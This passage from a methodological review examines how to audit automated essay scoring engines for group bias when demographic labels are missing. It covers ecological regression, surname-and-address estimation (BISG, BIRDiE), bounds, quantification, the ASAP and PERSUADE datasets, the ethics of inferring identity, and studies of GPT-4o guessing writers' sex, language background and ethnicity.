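This refinement is not possible with ASAP, because its demographic estimates come from state figures and the public files do not link essays to schools. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ch'ng and Chua, 2026) describes the original collection as containing only text and scores.

### Regression across schools

To get a single estimate instead of a range, an analyst needs an assumption. Goodman (1953), in *Ecological Regressions and Behavior of Individuals*, worked out what follows if each group's average is the same everywhere. Let $x_j$ be the non-white share of the writers at school $j$. The school's average machine–human difference is then

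$$D_j = d_W + (d_N - d_W)\,x_j,$$

which is a straight line. The analyst fits the line to the schools' figures and reads off its value at $x = 0$ for white students and at $x = 1$ for non-white students.

Suppose 20 per cent of the writers at School A and 80 per cent at School B are non-white. The average differences are −0.01 and −0.07, in standard deviations of human scores. The average falls by 0.06 as the non-white share rises by 0.60, a slope of −0.10. Extending the line gives +0.01 for white students and −0.09 for non-white students, which looks like a bias close to the subgroup limit.

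Other explanations fit the same two averages exactly:

| What affects the scores | White, School A | Non-white, School A | White, School B | Non-white, School B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student's group | +0.01 | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Only the school | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Both, in opposite directions | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

If only the school matters, the engine underscores everyone at School B equally. If both matter, non-white students do better than white students at each school, relative to their human scores, although the regression shows the reverse. All three patterns are cases of one formula,

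$$M - H = a + \delta\,z + \gamma\,x_j + \text{error},$$

where $z$ is 1 for a non-white student and 0 for a white one. Here $\delta$ is the difference between students at the same school, and $\gamma$ describes how scoring changes with the school's composition, whatever the student's own group. Regression across schools estimates only the sum $\delta + \gamma$, which is −0.10 in every row of the table. Data from a thousand schools would fall on the same line and leave the same ambiguity.

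Goodman's method therefore assumes that $\gamma$ is zero, meaning a group's average machine–human difference does not change with the school's composition. Group averages may still vary between schools, as long as the variation is unrelated to composition.

There are good reasons to doubt this in essay scoring. Schools teach different essay formats, and an engine may underscore essays in a format that is common in one kind of school. An engine that pulls its predictions towards the middle will also overscore essays from schools with low average scores. If those schools have more non-white students, this effect makes $\gamma$ positive and can hide real underscoring of non-white students.

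The explanations also call for different remedies. If only the school matters and the two schools are the same size, non-white students still lose more on average (0.058, against 0.022 for white students) because more of them attend School B. This gap is about a third of the one the regression estimates. To reduce it, a developer would need to find out what is unusual about essays from School B, rather than look for features that differ between ethnic groups within a school.

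This reversal has occurred in census data. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, found that US states with more immigrants in 1930 had lower illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but that among individuals, immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of +0.12). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy among the native-born was high.

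Goodman's regression can also produce impossible estimates. Suppose an engine underscores 4 per cent of essays at a school where 20 per cent of writers are non-white, and 28 per cent at a school where 80 per cent are. The fitted line gives an underscoring rate of 36 per cent for non-white students and −4 per cent for white students. If each school has 100 essays, non-white students wrote 100 of the 200. A rate of 36 per cent would mean that 36 of their essays were underscored, but the engine underscored only 32 essays in total.

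King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined regression with the method of bounds to prevent such results. For each school, the analyst finds every pair of group rates that would produce the school's total. The analyst then assumes that the true pairs follow a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and uses data from all the schools to estimate where each school's pair probably lies. The estimates always stay within the bounds. But the basic version still assumes that the group rates are unrelated to the school's composition. Analysts can build such a relationship into the model, but they cannot confirm from the school totals that it is the right one.

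Even when the assumption holds, school averages give less precise estimates than individual labels. For example, a study might have 50 schools with 100 essays each, where the non-white share averages 50% and has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across schools. If machine and human scores correlate at 0.8, the regression would estimate the difference between the groups to within about 0.07 standard deviations. Individual labels for the same 5,000 essays would reduce that margin to about 0.035. Random errors in the schools' percentages also flatten the fitted line, which makes a real difference look smaller.

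A sample of labels from School B could directly distinguish between the explanations in the table, which predict gaps of −0.10, zero and +0.05 between non-white and white students there. Measuring the gap to within 0.05 would take about 1,230 essays from each group. Most schools don't have that many, so an analyst would need to pool labelled essays from several similar schools and compare students within each one.

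### Uses for population proportions

Population proportions are more useful for describing a collection of essays than for testing an engine. An agency can use them to see that a group is probably too small to study, or to decide which schools to oversample. To collect 154 essays from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the state, an agency would need about 3,080 random essays, but only about 257 from schools where the group makes up 60 per cent. Group members at those schools may write differently from members elsewhere, so the smaller sample does not always represent the whole group.

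When some essays do have group labels, proportions allow the analyst to reweight the results for a different population. The estimated average difference in the new population is

$$D_{\text{new}} = \sum_g P_g\,d_g,$$

where $P_g$ is group $g$'s share of that population and $d_g$ is the average difference among its labelled essays. Suppose that white students wrote 80 per cent of the labelled essays, with an average difference of +0.02, and non-white students wrote the rest, with an average of −0.08. The overall average is zero. In a state where half the students are non-white, the same engine would have an average of −0.03. The labelled essays supply the group differences here, and the proportions only weight them. The calculation also assumes that the labelled writers in each group resemble that group's members in the new state.

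### How ASAP became the standard benchmark

None of these methods could recover group differences from ASAP, but the collection was free and easy to use. It includes 12,978 public essays with human scores. Researchers later adopted a standard five-part split of these essays for training and testing, which let them compare new engines on the same essays. *Beyond Score Prediction* still used that split in July 2026. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) calls ASAP "the critical resource" for research on automated essay scoring.

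For more than a decade, developers could show that a new engine had a higher QWK than an older one, but could not calculate QWK separately for Black students or English learners. Madnani and colleagues had to make up native languages for the students who wrote these same essays.

### PERSUADE

PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays from US students in grades 6 to 12, made such comparisons possible. Smith (2025), in *Improving Student Writing Through AI*, traces it to a 2019 conversation about the lack of school data for AI development. Eight organizations and states provided about 600,000 essays. The Learning Agency Lab, an education non-profit, and university researchers chose just over 25,000 of them.

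*The persuasive essays for rating, selecting, and understanding argumentative and discourse elements* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of PERSUADE, which has 12,875 essays on seven prompts that ask students to use a source text and 13,121 on eight prompts that need no source. It includes labels for the parts of each argument, such as claims and evidence, but no essay scores. PERSUADE 2.0 added an overall score from 1 to 6 for each essay and ratings of how effective each part of the argument was.

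To check coverage, PERSUADE's developers compared the writers' sex, ethnicity and economic status with national proportions for public secondary schools and found a close match. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) reports that PERSUADE 2.0 is 44.5 per cent white, 25.2 per cent Latino, 19.1 per cent Black and 6.7 per cent Asian or Pacific Islander. Native American students wrote only 0.5 per cent of the essays, or about 130 across all the prompts, which is too few to estimate reliably how an engine treats them, even in a collection this large.

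Even when a sample's group percentages closely match the population's, the writers within each group may not be typical. PERSUADE's developers excluded essays that had fewer than 150 words or in which less than 75 per cent of the words were correctly spelled American English. These rules probably removed more work by English learners and students with disabilities, whose essays are shorter on average even in the final collection. The remaining English learners are likely to be stronger writers than English learners in general. An engine that badly mis-scores very short or heavily misspelled essays could therefore look fairer on PERSUADE than it would be in a state test.

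The labels still allow direct comparisons. For example, Kwako and Ormerod found small differences between machine and human scoring by sex and between Black and white students.

### ASAP 2.0

ASAP 2.0, the successor to the original ASAP dataset, was used in a competition that ended in July 2024. In *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*, Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025) present it as a remedy for the original's lack of demographic data, a consistent rubric and the source texts that students had read. Every essay in ASAP 2.0 responds to a source text and has a single score from 1 to 6. The public collection has 24,728 essays, according to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026).

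Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* that the developers kept roughly 5,200 more essays unpublished. A language model's training data may include public essays and their scores, which would make its scoring look better than it is. The unpublished essays avoid that problem and have demographic labels.

The two newer collections, ASAP 2.0 and PERSUADE 2.0, overlap. *RubricWorld* (2026) states that the ASAP 2.0 essays come from PERSUADE 2.0, but this can be true of only about half of them, because PERSUADE has fewer than 13,000 source-based essays. A result on ASAP 2.0 is therefore not fully independent confirmation of a result on PERSUADE.

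### Gaps in the new labels

In both collections, all or nearly all essays have sex and ethnicity labels, but other labels are often missing. The table shows the percentage of essays with each label. The figures for the first version of PERSUADE come from Crossley and colleagues, those for PERSUADE 2.0 from Kwako and Ormerod, and those for ASAP 2.0 from Ch'ng and Chua.

| Label | PERSUADE, first version | PERSUADE 2.0 | ASAP 2.0 |
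|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |
| English learner | 95.3% | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| Economic disadvantage | 79.9% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| Disability | 95.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |

The two sets of PERSUADE figures disagree about disability, so an analyst should count the labels in the actual file before relying on either.

Most of the missing labels seem to be missing for whole prompts. Kwako and Ormerod report no results by economic status or disability for three of the 15 prompts (phones and driving, car-free cities, and the electoral college). Those prompts account for 5,154 of the 25,884 essays in their analysis, or 19.9 per cent, almost exactly the share of essays without these labels. The prompts on car-free cities and the electoral college are source-based and together have 3,992 essays. About 4,000 essays in ASAP 2.0 lack the same two labels, which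 suggests that they come from these two prompts. The prompt on phones and driving also has no results for English learners.

For these prompts, an analyst who wants to compare students by economic status has no labels to work with, as in ASAP. Labels on the other prompts help only if the engine scores the groups in the same way on every prompt. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) kept only six of the PERSUADE prompts, partly because others lacked demographic information.

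The missing labels also make the collection's overall composition uncertain. In PERSUADE 2.0, 37.1 per cent of essays are labelled as written by economically disadvantaged students, and another 20.1 per cent have no economic label. By the method of bounds, the true share is therefore between 37.1 and 57.2 per cent.

Ch'ng and Chua trained a scoring model on essays combined with demographic information and entered "Unknown" wherever a label was missing. They warned that the model might learn false associations between that word and the scores. This could happen if the missing labels come from particular prompts, because "Unknown" would then largely identify the prompt, and average scores can differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to the writers' backgrounds.

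Two raters scored each PERSUADE essay, with a QWK of 0.745 between them, but the public file contains only the final score. Analysts therefore cannot use it to estimate rater error for each group, which the corrections based on true scores require. The original ASAP's public essays include separate scores from two raters but have no group labels. Kwako and Ormerod add that PERSUADE has no independent set of unbiased questions for an analysis of differential item functioning, and that no other public essay collection had one in 2024.

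## Estimating each student's group from names, addresses and schools

Even without students' ethnicity or sex on file, a testing agency usually has their names and schools, and often their home addresses. An analyst can use these to estimate the probability that each student belongs to each group. Unlike school-wide percentages, these estimates allow comparisons between students within a school as well as between schools. But accurate probabilities can still give a badly wrong estimate of how fairly an engine scores a group's essays.

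### From a surname and an address to a probability

The usual US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers introduced in 2008. It later spread to lending, where the law stops companies from recording applicants' ethnicity for most non-mortgage loans. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, note that a US regulator used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

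BISG starts with the ethnic distribution of people who share a surname, which the US Census Bureau publishes for common names. It then updates that distribution by the share of each group's members who live in the student's area. For group $r$, surname $s$ and area $g$,

$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}.$$

The table works through an invented surname and area, with only three groups for simplicity.

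| Step | White | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Group members living in this area, per 100,000 nationally | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Product of the two rows | 1.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability (product divided by the total, 6.6) | 15% | 82% | 3% |

The surname alone makes the student slightly more likely to be white than Black. Adding the address raises the probability that the student is Black to 82 per cent. The second row shows each group's concentration in the area rather than the area's ethnic mix, because the surname figures already reflect each group's national size and using the mix would count it twice.

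The formula requires surname and area to be unrelated within each group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that this fails for broad categories. Among Asian Americans, for example, people named Gupta are more likely than others to live in the eastern US. The census figures must also fit the people under study. Test-takers are younger than the general population and may have a different ethnic mix. McCartan and colleagues advise using the study population's known mix where possible.

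### First names and school composition

First names can give a similar estimate of sex. The US Social Security Administration publishes the number of girls and boys given each first name in each year. If 950 girls and 50 boys born in a student's birth year were given the student's name, the estimated probability that the student is a girl is 0.95. The birth year matters because some names once given mostly to boys are now given mostly to girls. Birthplace matters too, since Andrea is usually a woman's name in the US and a man's name in Italy.

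BISG can use a school's ethnic composition instead of the neighbourhood's. School composition describes students rather than residents of all ages, so it may fit test-takers better. Used alone, it gives every student at a school the same probability of belonging to a group, which amounts to inference from school totals. Adding surnames allows the probabilities to differ between students at the same school.

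A school's overall demographics can still differ from those of the students whose essays are scored. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed a developer of tutoring software who knew a school's demographics but could not tell whether only its gifted or remedial students used the product. The same problem would arise if only one programme within a school sent its essays to a scoring engine.

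### Accuracy by group

One way to judge the probabilities is to measure how often a random member of a group has a higher estimated probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Imai et al. (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, report 89.8 per cent for white people, 91.7 for Black people, 91.9 for Hispanic people and 82.2 for Asian people. For people in the remaining "other" category the figure is 59.0, little better than guessing.

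*Addressing census data problems in race imputation* (Imai, Olivella and Rosenman) identifies two causes of error. The census sometimes counts no members of a minority group in a place where some do live, so their estimated probability of belonging to that group is zero, whatever their surname. Many minority surnames are also missing from the census list. The revised method allows for errors in the census counts and adds name data from other sources.

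*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) compared BISG with machine learning on voter files from four states. Machine learning classified individuals more accurately, but the accuracy of every method varied substantially between states, so a figure published for one population is a poor guide to accuracy in another. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, found that adding more information about each person can affect accuracy differently for majority and minority groups.

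The name tables that standard BISG needs may not exist outside the US. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces them with lists of names typical of each group. It matched standard BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina, and its developers also used it to predict religious sect in Lebanon.

### Most likely labels and weights

An analyst can turn the probabilities into a comparison in two common ways. One is to assign each student the most likely label and then treat the labels as true. The other is to count each student partly in every group. If student $i$ has probability $p_i$ of belonging to the group and a machine–human difference of $D_i$, the group's weighted average is

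$$\hat{d} = \frac{\sum_i p_i D_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

A student with an 82 per cent probability of being Black counts as 0.82 of a Black student. This avoids treating the probability as a certainty, but it does not remove the bias.

The effect of wrong labels is easiest to derive with two groups, A and B, whose true average machine–human differences are $d_A$ and $d_B$. Let $\pi_A$ be the precision of label A, meaning the share of students with that label who really belong to group A, and define $\pi_B$ in the same way. If labelling errors are unrelated to the machine–human difference within each group, the averages for students with each label are

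$$\pi_A d_A + (1-\pi_A)d_B \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_B d_B + (1-\pi_B)d_A.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{observed difference} = (\pi_A + \pi_B - 1)(d_A - d_B).$$

With precisions of 0.8 and 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7, so a true difference of 0.10 standard deviations appears as 0.07. If both precisions were 0.5, the measured difference would be zero.

Precision can be low even when most labels are right. If group B makes up 10 per cent of 1,000 students and the method labels 90 per cent of each group correctly, it gives label B to 90 of the 100 students in group B, but also to 90 of the 900 in group A. Precision is then only 0.5 for B and about 0.99 for A, and a true difference of 0.10 between the groups shrinks to about 0.05.

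Weighting students by their probabilities can shrink the estimated difference further. Suppose half the students have a 0.9 probability of being Latino and the other half have a 0.2 probability. The engine scores Latino students 0.10 too low and everyone else correctly, whatever their surname. The average errors for the two halves are −0.09 and −0.02, so assigning each student the more likely label gives a difference of −0.07. Weighting gives averages of about −0.077 for Latino students and −0.028 for the rest, a difference of about −0.05, because every Latino student's error also counts partly towards the average for the rest.

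### Errors related to neighbourhood or income

Labelling errors are often not random. Argyle and Barber found in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* that BISG was most likely to misclassify members of minorities as white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. If students from such areas write differently from other members of their group, the students BISG assigns to that group do not represent it.

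Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, showed how estimating people's group from where they live can distort a comparison. In their example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor neighbourhood with the same population. The advantaged group makes up 70 per cent of the rich neighbourhood and 30 per cent of the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. Labelling everyone by the majority group in their neighbourhood gives an estimated gap of 100 points.

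The next table applies the same 70–30 split to essay scores. Group A is the majority in North and group B in South. The middle columns give average machine–human differences in standard deviations. Each gap is group B's average minus group A's.

| Pattern | A, North | B, North | A, South | B, South | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group matters | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.016 |
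| Only the neighbourhood matters | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Group matters, South scored 0.04 higher | 0 | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.084 | 0 | 0 |
| Group matters, South scored 0.08 higher | 0 | −0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.068 | +0.04 | +0.016 |

In the first row, random errors shrink the estimated gap. In the second, the labels make it more than twice the true gap. If South is the lower-scoring neighbourhood, the third and fourth rows could describe an engine that pulls its scores towards the middle. The higher scores in South hide the underscoring of group B in one of these rows and make the engine appear to favour group B in the other.

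Weighting is correct only in the second row, where students in the same neighbourhood have the same average difference whatever their group. More generally, Chen and colleagues proved that weighting is unbiased if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxies. If a group does worse than its neighbours in most places, weighting understates the gap.

They tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from people whose ethnicity was known, using only the ethnic mix of each applicant's census tract as a proxy. Labels exaggerated the white–Black and white–Hispanic gaps in approval rates, and weights understated them. Raising the probability threshold for assigning a label from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 per cent and exaggerated the gaps further.

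### Using surnames to reduce the bias

McCartan and colleagues replace the assumption behind weighting with a different one. They assume that people of the same group in the same area have the same expected outcome whatever their surname. Under that assumption, the average machine–human difference at probability $p$ is

$$E[D \mid p] = d_B + (d_A-d_B)\,p.$$

This is Goodman's straight line again, with each student's probability in place of a school's percentage. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the average falls by 0.07 as the probability rises by 0.7. Extending the line to probabilities of 0 and 1 gives the correct averages of 0 for other students and −0.10 for Latino students. The estimate needs about twice as many essays as one using true labels for the same margin of error.

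Their full method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), estimates how often each outcome occurs in each group. For essays, the outcomes could be underscored, matched and overscored. The program first estimates the outcome rates from the BISG probabilities. It then revises each person's group probabilities using that person's outcome, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Unlike Goodman's single line, it can let outcome rates vary by area.

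McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 percentage points.

| Method | Estimated gap | Share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by BISG probabilities | 24.1 points | 44% |
| Most likely label | 32.5 points | 60% |
| BIRDiE, preferred version | 48.5 points | 89% |

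The most likely BISG label was correct for 79.6 per cent of these voters, but labelling everyone white would have done nearly as well, because about 71 per cent were white. If weighting shrank a gap in essay scoring by the same proportion, an SMD gap of −0.15 would appear as −0.07.

It is still unclear which assumption suits essays. Weighting assumes that an engine treats the essays of a Latino and a non-Latino student alike on average if both are named Martin and live on the same street, which seems unlikely if they speak different languages at home. BIRDiE assumes that the engine treats the essays of a Latino student named Martin and a Latino neighbour named Hernández alike on average. The engine does not see their names, which helps, but their surnames may still be related to the languages their families speak. The problem is worse for Asian students, whose surnames can indicate whether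 their families are Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. McCartan and colleagues suggest adding the surname's likely national origin to the model and checking whether the estimate changes.

The data cannot show which assumption is correct. In the Latino example, averages of −0.09 and −0.02 would also arise if the engine's errors depended only on characteristics associated with surname and address, and not on the student's group itself. The true gap would then be −0.05, which weighting would estimate correctly, while BIRDiE would give an estimate twice as large.

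### The range of possible differences

Kallus and colleagues proved that unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome, many different gaps are consistent with the same data, however large the sample. They therefore calculate the whole range of possible gaps, an approach called partial identification. For two groups, this amounts to applying the method of bounds to each combination of proxy values and adding up the results.

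Suppose 100 students each have a 0.9 probability of being Latino and another 100 each have a 0.2 probability. An engine underscores 25 essays in the first set and 10 in the second. The first set has 90 Latino students, so they wrote at least 15 of its 25 underscored essays and may have written all of them. The 20 Latino students in the second set may have written any number of its 10, including none. The underscoring rate for Latino students could therefore be anywhere from 9 percentage points lower than the rate for other students to 32 points higher.

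Better proxies narrow the range. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.05 and the numbers of underscored essays stayed the same, Latino students' underscoring rate would be 10 to 24 points higher than other students'. The analyst could then say that the engine underscores Latino students more often without assuming anything about names.

Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for the gap between groups in mortgage data when they used county, income or both as proxies for ethnicity. Every range included the true gap, but also included zero. The approach worked better for an algorithm that chose doses of the blood thinner warfarin, because the proxies included genes closely related to both ethnicity and the right dose. Those ranges showed that the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose. Surnames and addresses are usually much weaker proxies than these genes,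 so many essay-scoring checks would probably produce a range that includes zero.

### Estimating group shares without labelling students

In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) estimate each group's share of the people who received a decision and its share of those who did not, without having to label each person's group. This task is called quantification. The shares are enough to calculate the rate at which each group received the decision.

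For example, an engine underscores 200 of 1,000 essays. A small sample with known labels shows that a name-based classifier flags 80 per cent of Latino students and wrongly flags 10 per cent of others. If it flags a share $c$ of a set of essays, the estimated Latino share is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{c-0.10}{0.80-0.10}.$$

The classifier flags 45 per cent of the underscored essays and 24 per cent of the rest. Correcting for its errors gives estimated Latino shares of 50 and 20 per cent. By this estimate, Latino students wrote 100 of the 200 underscored essays and 160 of the other 800. The engine therefore underscored 100 of their 260 essays (38 per cent) and 100 of the 740 by other students (14 per cent). Using the flags as labels would have given 32 and 15 per cent, which understates the gap.

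This correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and in each set of essays. Fabris and colleagues rely less on this assumption by training a separate estimator for each set. In their experiments on demographic disparity (the gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions), quantification methods outperformed the most likely labels and weighting. Some methods estimated the gap accurately but classified individuals poorly, which helps protect privacy.

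### A small sample with self-reported labels

Most of these corrections become more credible if some students report their own group. Checking 200 students with each label would estimate precisions of 0.9 and 0.8 to within about 0.04 and 0.06. Dividing the observed difference of 0.07 by the multiplier of 0.7 then gives a corrected difference of 0.10, with uncertainty about the precisions adding an error of only about 0.01.

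The same sample is much less useful for testing whether labelling errors are related to the scores. Only about 60 of the 400 students would have wrong labels. If 40 of them were Latino students labelled as non-Latino, their average machine–human difference would have a margin of error of about 0.20, assuming machine and human scores correlate at 0.8. A sample large enough for a good test would often be large enough to compare the groups without proxies.

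Proxies can help build that larger sample. If a group makes up 5 per cent of students, an agency can survey more of the students with a high estimated probability of belonging to it. It must also survey some students with low probabilities and give their answers more weight, or it will miss group members whose names or addresses are unusual for the group. To limit bias from missing replies, the agency should select students at random within each probability band and follow up with those who do not answer.

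US school districts already record ethnicity, so they often don't need a survey. The scoring company could send a district the machine and human scores, and the district could return only the averages for each group. Using these records would be better than estimating ethnicity from surnames.

### Use in education

Few studies apply these methods directly to essay scoring. Public essay collections have no names or addresses, so only testing agencies, schools and their contractors could use most of the methods, and they rarely publish such work. Researchers who have demographic information for only some essays tend to discard the others. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024), for instance, removed every essay without demographic information, which left 20,626 essays on 12 prompts. If the information is missing for whole prompts, as seems to be the case in PERSUADE, discarding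 those essays means that fairness on those prompts is never checked.

A rare example from education is Project TALENT, a study of US high-school students that began in 1960. *Multiple Imputation of Race for Project TALENT* (Karr, 2014) describes a procedure for estimating race for all 377,015 students in the study's main file, using family information and the racial composition of each school. Multiple imputation fills in the missing labels several times, so that later analyses can reflect the uncertainty. The project did not involve scoring essays by machine.

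Holstein and colleagues provide evidence that education companies wanted such methods. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams and found that school policies and US privacy law typically stop companies that serve schools from collecting individual demographics. A few teams in the sample had tried to check fairness with regional or organization-level figures, but all quickly gave up for lack of time and resources. One interviewee asked, "Can we leverage this fuzzy data to [audit]?" and called it an intimidating research problem. Two of that person's teammates described their work on automated essay scoring.

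Practitioners outside education also wanted tools for checking fairness without individual demographics. In a survey of 267 practitioners, 70 per cent of those who answered the question said such tools would be at least very useful. A hiring team in the interviews had built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it. The data scientist who described the tool called it "buggy".

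### Objections to estimating identity

Critics object that the estimates are wrong too often, especially for small groups. Defenders reply that an agency needs a reliable group average, not a correct label for each student. In North Carolina, BIRDiE came much closer to the true gap than labels did, using the same imperfect probabilities. But this does not help students in the "other" category, for whom BISG has almost no information, and an agency has no good way to check how the scoring treats them without asking them.

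Privacy is another concern, because students who gave their names to sit a test did not agree to have their ethnicity estimated. A company could also use the estimates for purposes other than checking fairness. Quantification reduces this risk when its predictions for individuals are too inaccurate to be worth misusing. An agency can also keep the probabilities from the people who score essays or make decisions, and delete them after the check. Some researchers have proposed encryption that would let companies use demographic data only for audits. The people Holstein and colleagues interviewed expected that it would still be hard to convince schools and policymakers that such systems were secure.

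The most fundamental objection is that the method misdescribes people. It assigns them an identity from outside, and no one can tell from a first name how a student understands their own gender. Fixed categories also fit some people badly, including students whose parents belong to different groups. Fabris and colleagues accept that assigning identities from outside can itself do harm and that self-reported labels are preferable. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues also describe the worry that demographic data may encourage small adjustments to an algorithm when more radical change is needed.

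Supporters reply that without figures for each group, unequal treatment can go unnoticed. The Urban Institute's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021) argues that such figures can confirm suspected disparities and help communities argue for a fairer distribution of resources. This is a good reason to estimate group averages when self-reports are unavailable, but not to put an estimated ethnicity in a student's record, where it could stay with the student and would not improve the check for unequal treatment.

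## Guessing the writer's group from the essay

When an essay collection has no names, addresses or schools, researchers can guess a writer's group only from the text. This is the usual situation. In 2024, *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* listed only two public essay collections with demographic labels, PERSUADE 2.0 and the much smaller ELLIPSE. A language model can guess a writer's sex, ethnicity or first language from an essay.

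An auditor may use such guesses to fill in missing group labels and then compare the groups' scores. This requires accurate guesses whose errors are unrelated to the scoring engine's errors. A researcher may instead use them to test whether a scoring model could be responding to group identity. For that purpose, the guesses only need to be better than chance. Such accuracy would show that the essays contain signs of the writer's group, but not that those signs affect the scores.

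### GPT-4o's guesses of sex and first language

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, researchers at Monash University tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 5,592 essays from six PERSUADE prompts. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed each writer's sex, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay. It could answer "uncertain" about either trait. The instructions included three example essays, with human scores of 1, 3 and 6, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran each task five times with different wording, then took the majority guess and the average score.

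GPT-4o offered a guess about the language background of 99 per cent of writers, and its accuracy averaged 82 per cent across the six prompts. Answering "native" every time would have averaged 92 per cent, because only 561 of the writers were non-native speakers. GPT-4o did better than that on only one prompt, about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. Its accuracy there was 86 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for always answering "native".

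It guessed the writer's sex for only 8 per cent of essays, or about 450, and was right for 92 per cent of those. These essays are unlikely to be typical. A student who mentions playing on the girls' football team, for example, reveals her sex.

GPT-4o's guesses about whether writers were native speakers would make poor labels for a fairness audit. On the prompt about grades and extracurricular activities, 37 of 807 writers were non-native, and GPT-4o guessed wrong for about 193. Even if it had recognized all 37, it would also have labelled about 193 native speakers as non-native, so at most 16 per cent of its "non-native" labels were right. If those errors were unrelated to the scoring, an audit using these labels would show a true difference of 0.10 standard deviations between the groups as 0.016 or less.

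Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the labels. PERSUADE records whether a student is an English learner, and the researchers counted everyone else as a native speaker. A student who grew up speaking Spanish and is now fluent in English would count as a native speaker.

### Correct guesses and scoring errors

The Monash researchers then tested whether GPT-4o's scoring errors were related to its guesses. They fitted the regression

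$$\text{error} = a + bN + cC + dNC,$$

where $N$ is 1 for a non-native writer and $C$ is 1 if GPT-4o guessed the writer's language background correctly. The regression gave extra weight to the smaller group. Across all six prompts, $d$ was 0.50 score points and statistically significant. The researchers concluded that scoring errors for non-native writers increase when the model correctly identifies them. The equivalent figure for sex was 0.04 and not significant.

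The meaning of a correct guess depends on the writer. It is "native" for a native speaker and "non-native" for anyone else. The next table rearranges the four averages implied by the regression according to the guess itself. (The few "uncertain" answers count as wrong guesses.)

| Writer | Guessed native | Guessed non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Essays that GPT-4o classified as non-native writing had higher average errors in both groups. Part of the pattern is therefore tied to writing that resembles a learner's English, whoever wrote it. GPT-4o guessed the writer's group and scored the essays in separate sessions, so the guesses could not have caused the errors, but the same features of the text may have influenced both.

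It is unclear whether GPT-4o was too generous or too harsh with the non-native writers it recognized, because the researchers do not state which score they subtracted from which. The errors must have a sign, since some of the fitted averages for individual prompts are below zero. The results also varied by prompt, with the coefficient $d$ significantly positive on three and significantly negative on one. Two thirds of the non-native writers answered the distance-learning prompt, and the other prompts had only 26 to 60 non-native writers each.

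### Inferring ethnicity to create training essays

In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) of the Educational Testing Service (ETS) examined whether language models could write extra training essays in the style of groups that are scarce in the data. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five student essays at a time from PERSUADE 2.0. All five had the same score and came from writers of one ethnic group, which the instructions did not name. The model had to infer the group and then write one to three new essays in the same style and at the same score.

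The guessed group was correct for about a third of the usable essays. Random guessing among five groups would be right about 20 per cent of the time.

| Group of the example writers | Correct, GPT-4 | Correct, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 57% | 44% |
| Black | 23% | 35% |
| Latino | 34% | 12% |
| White | 41% | 53% |
| Other | 1% | 16% |
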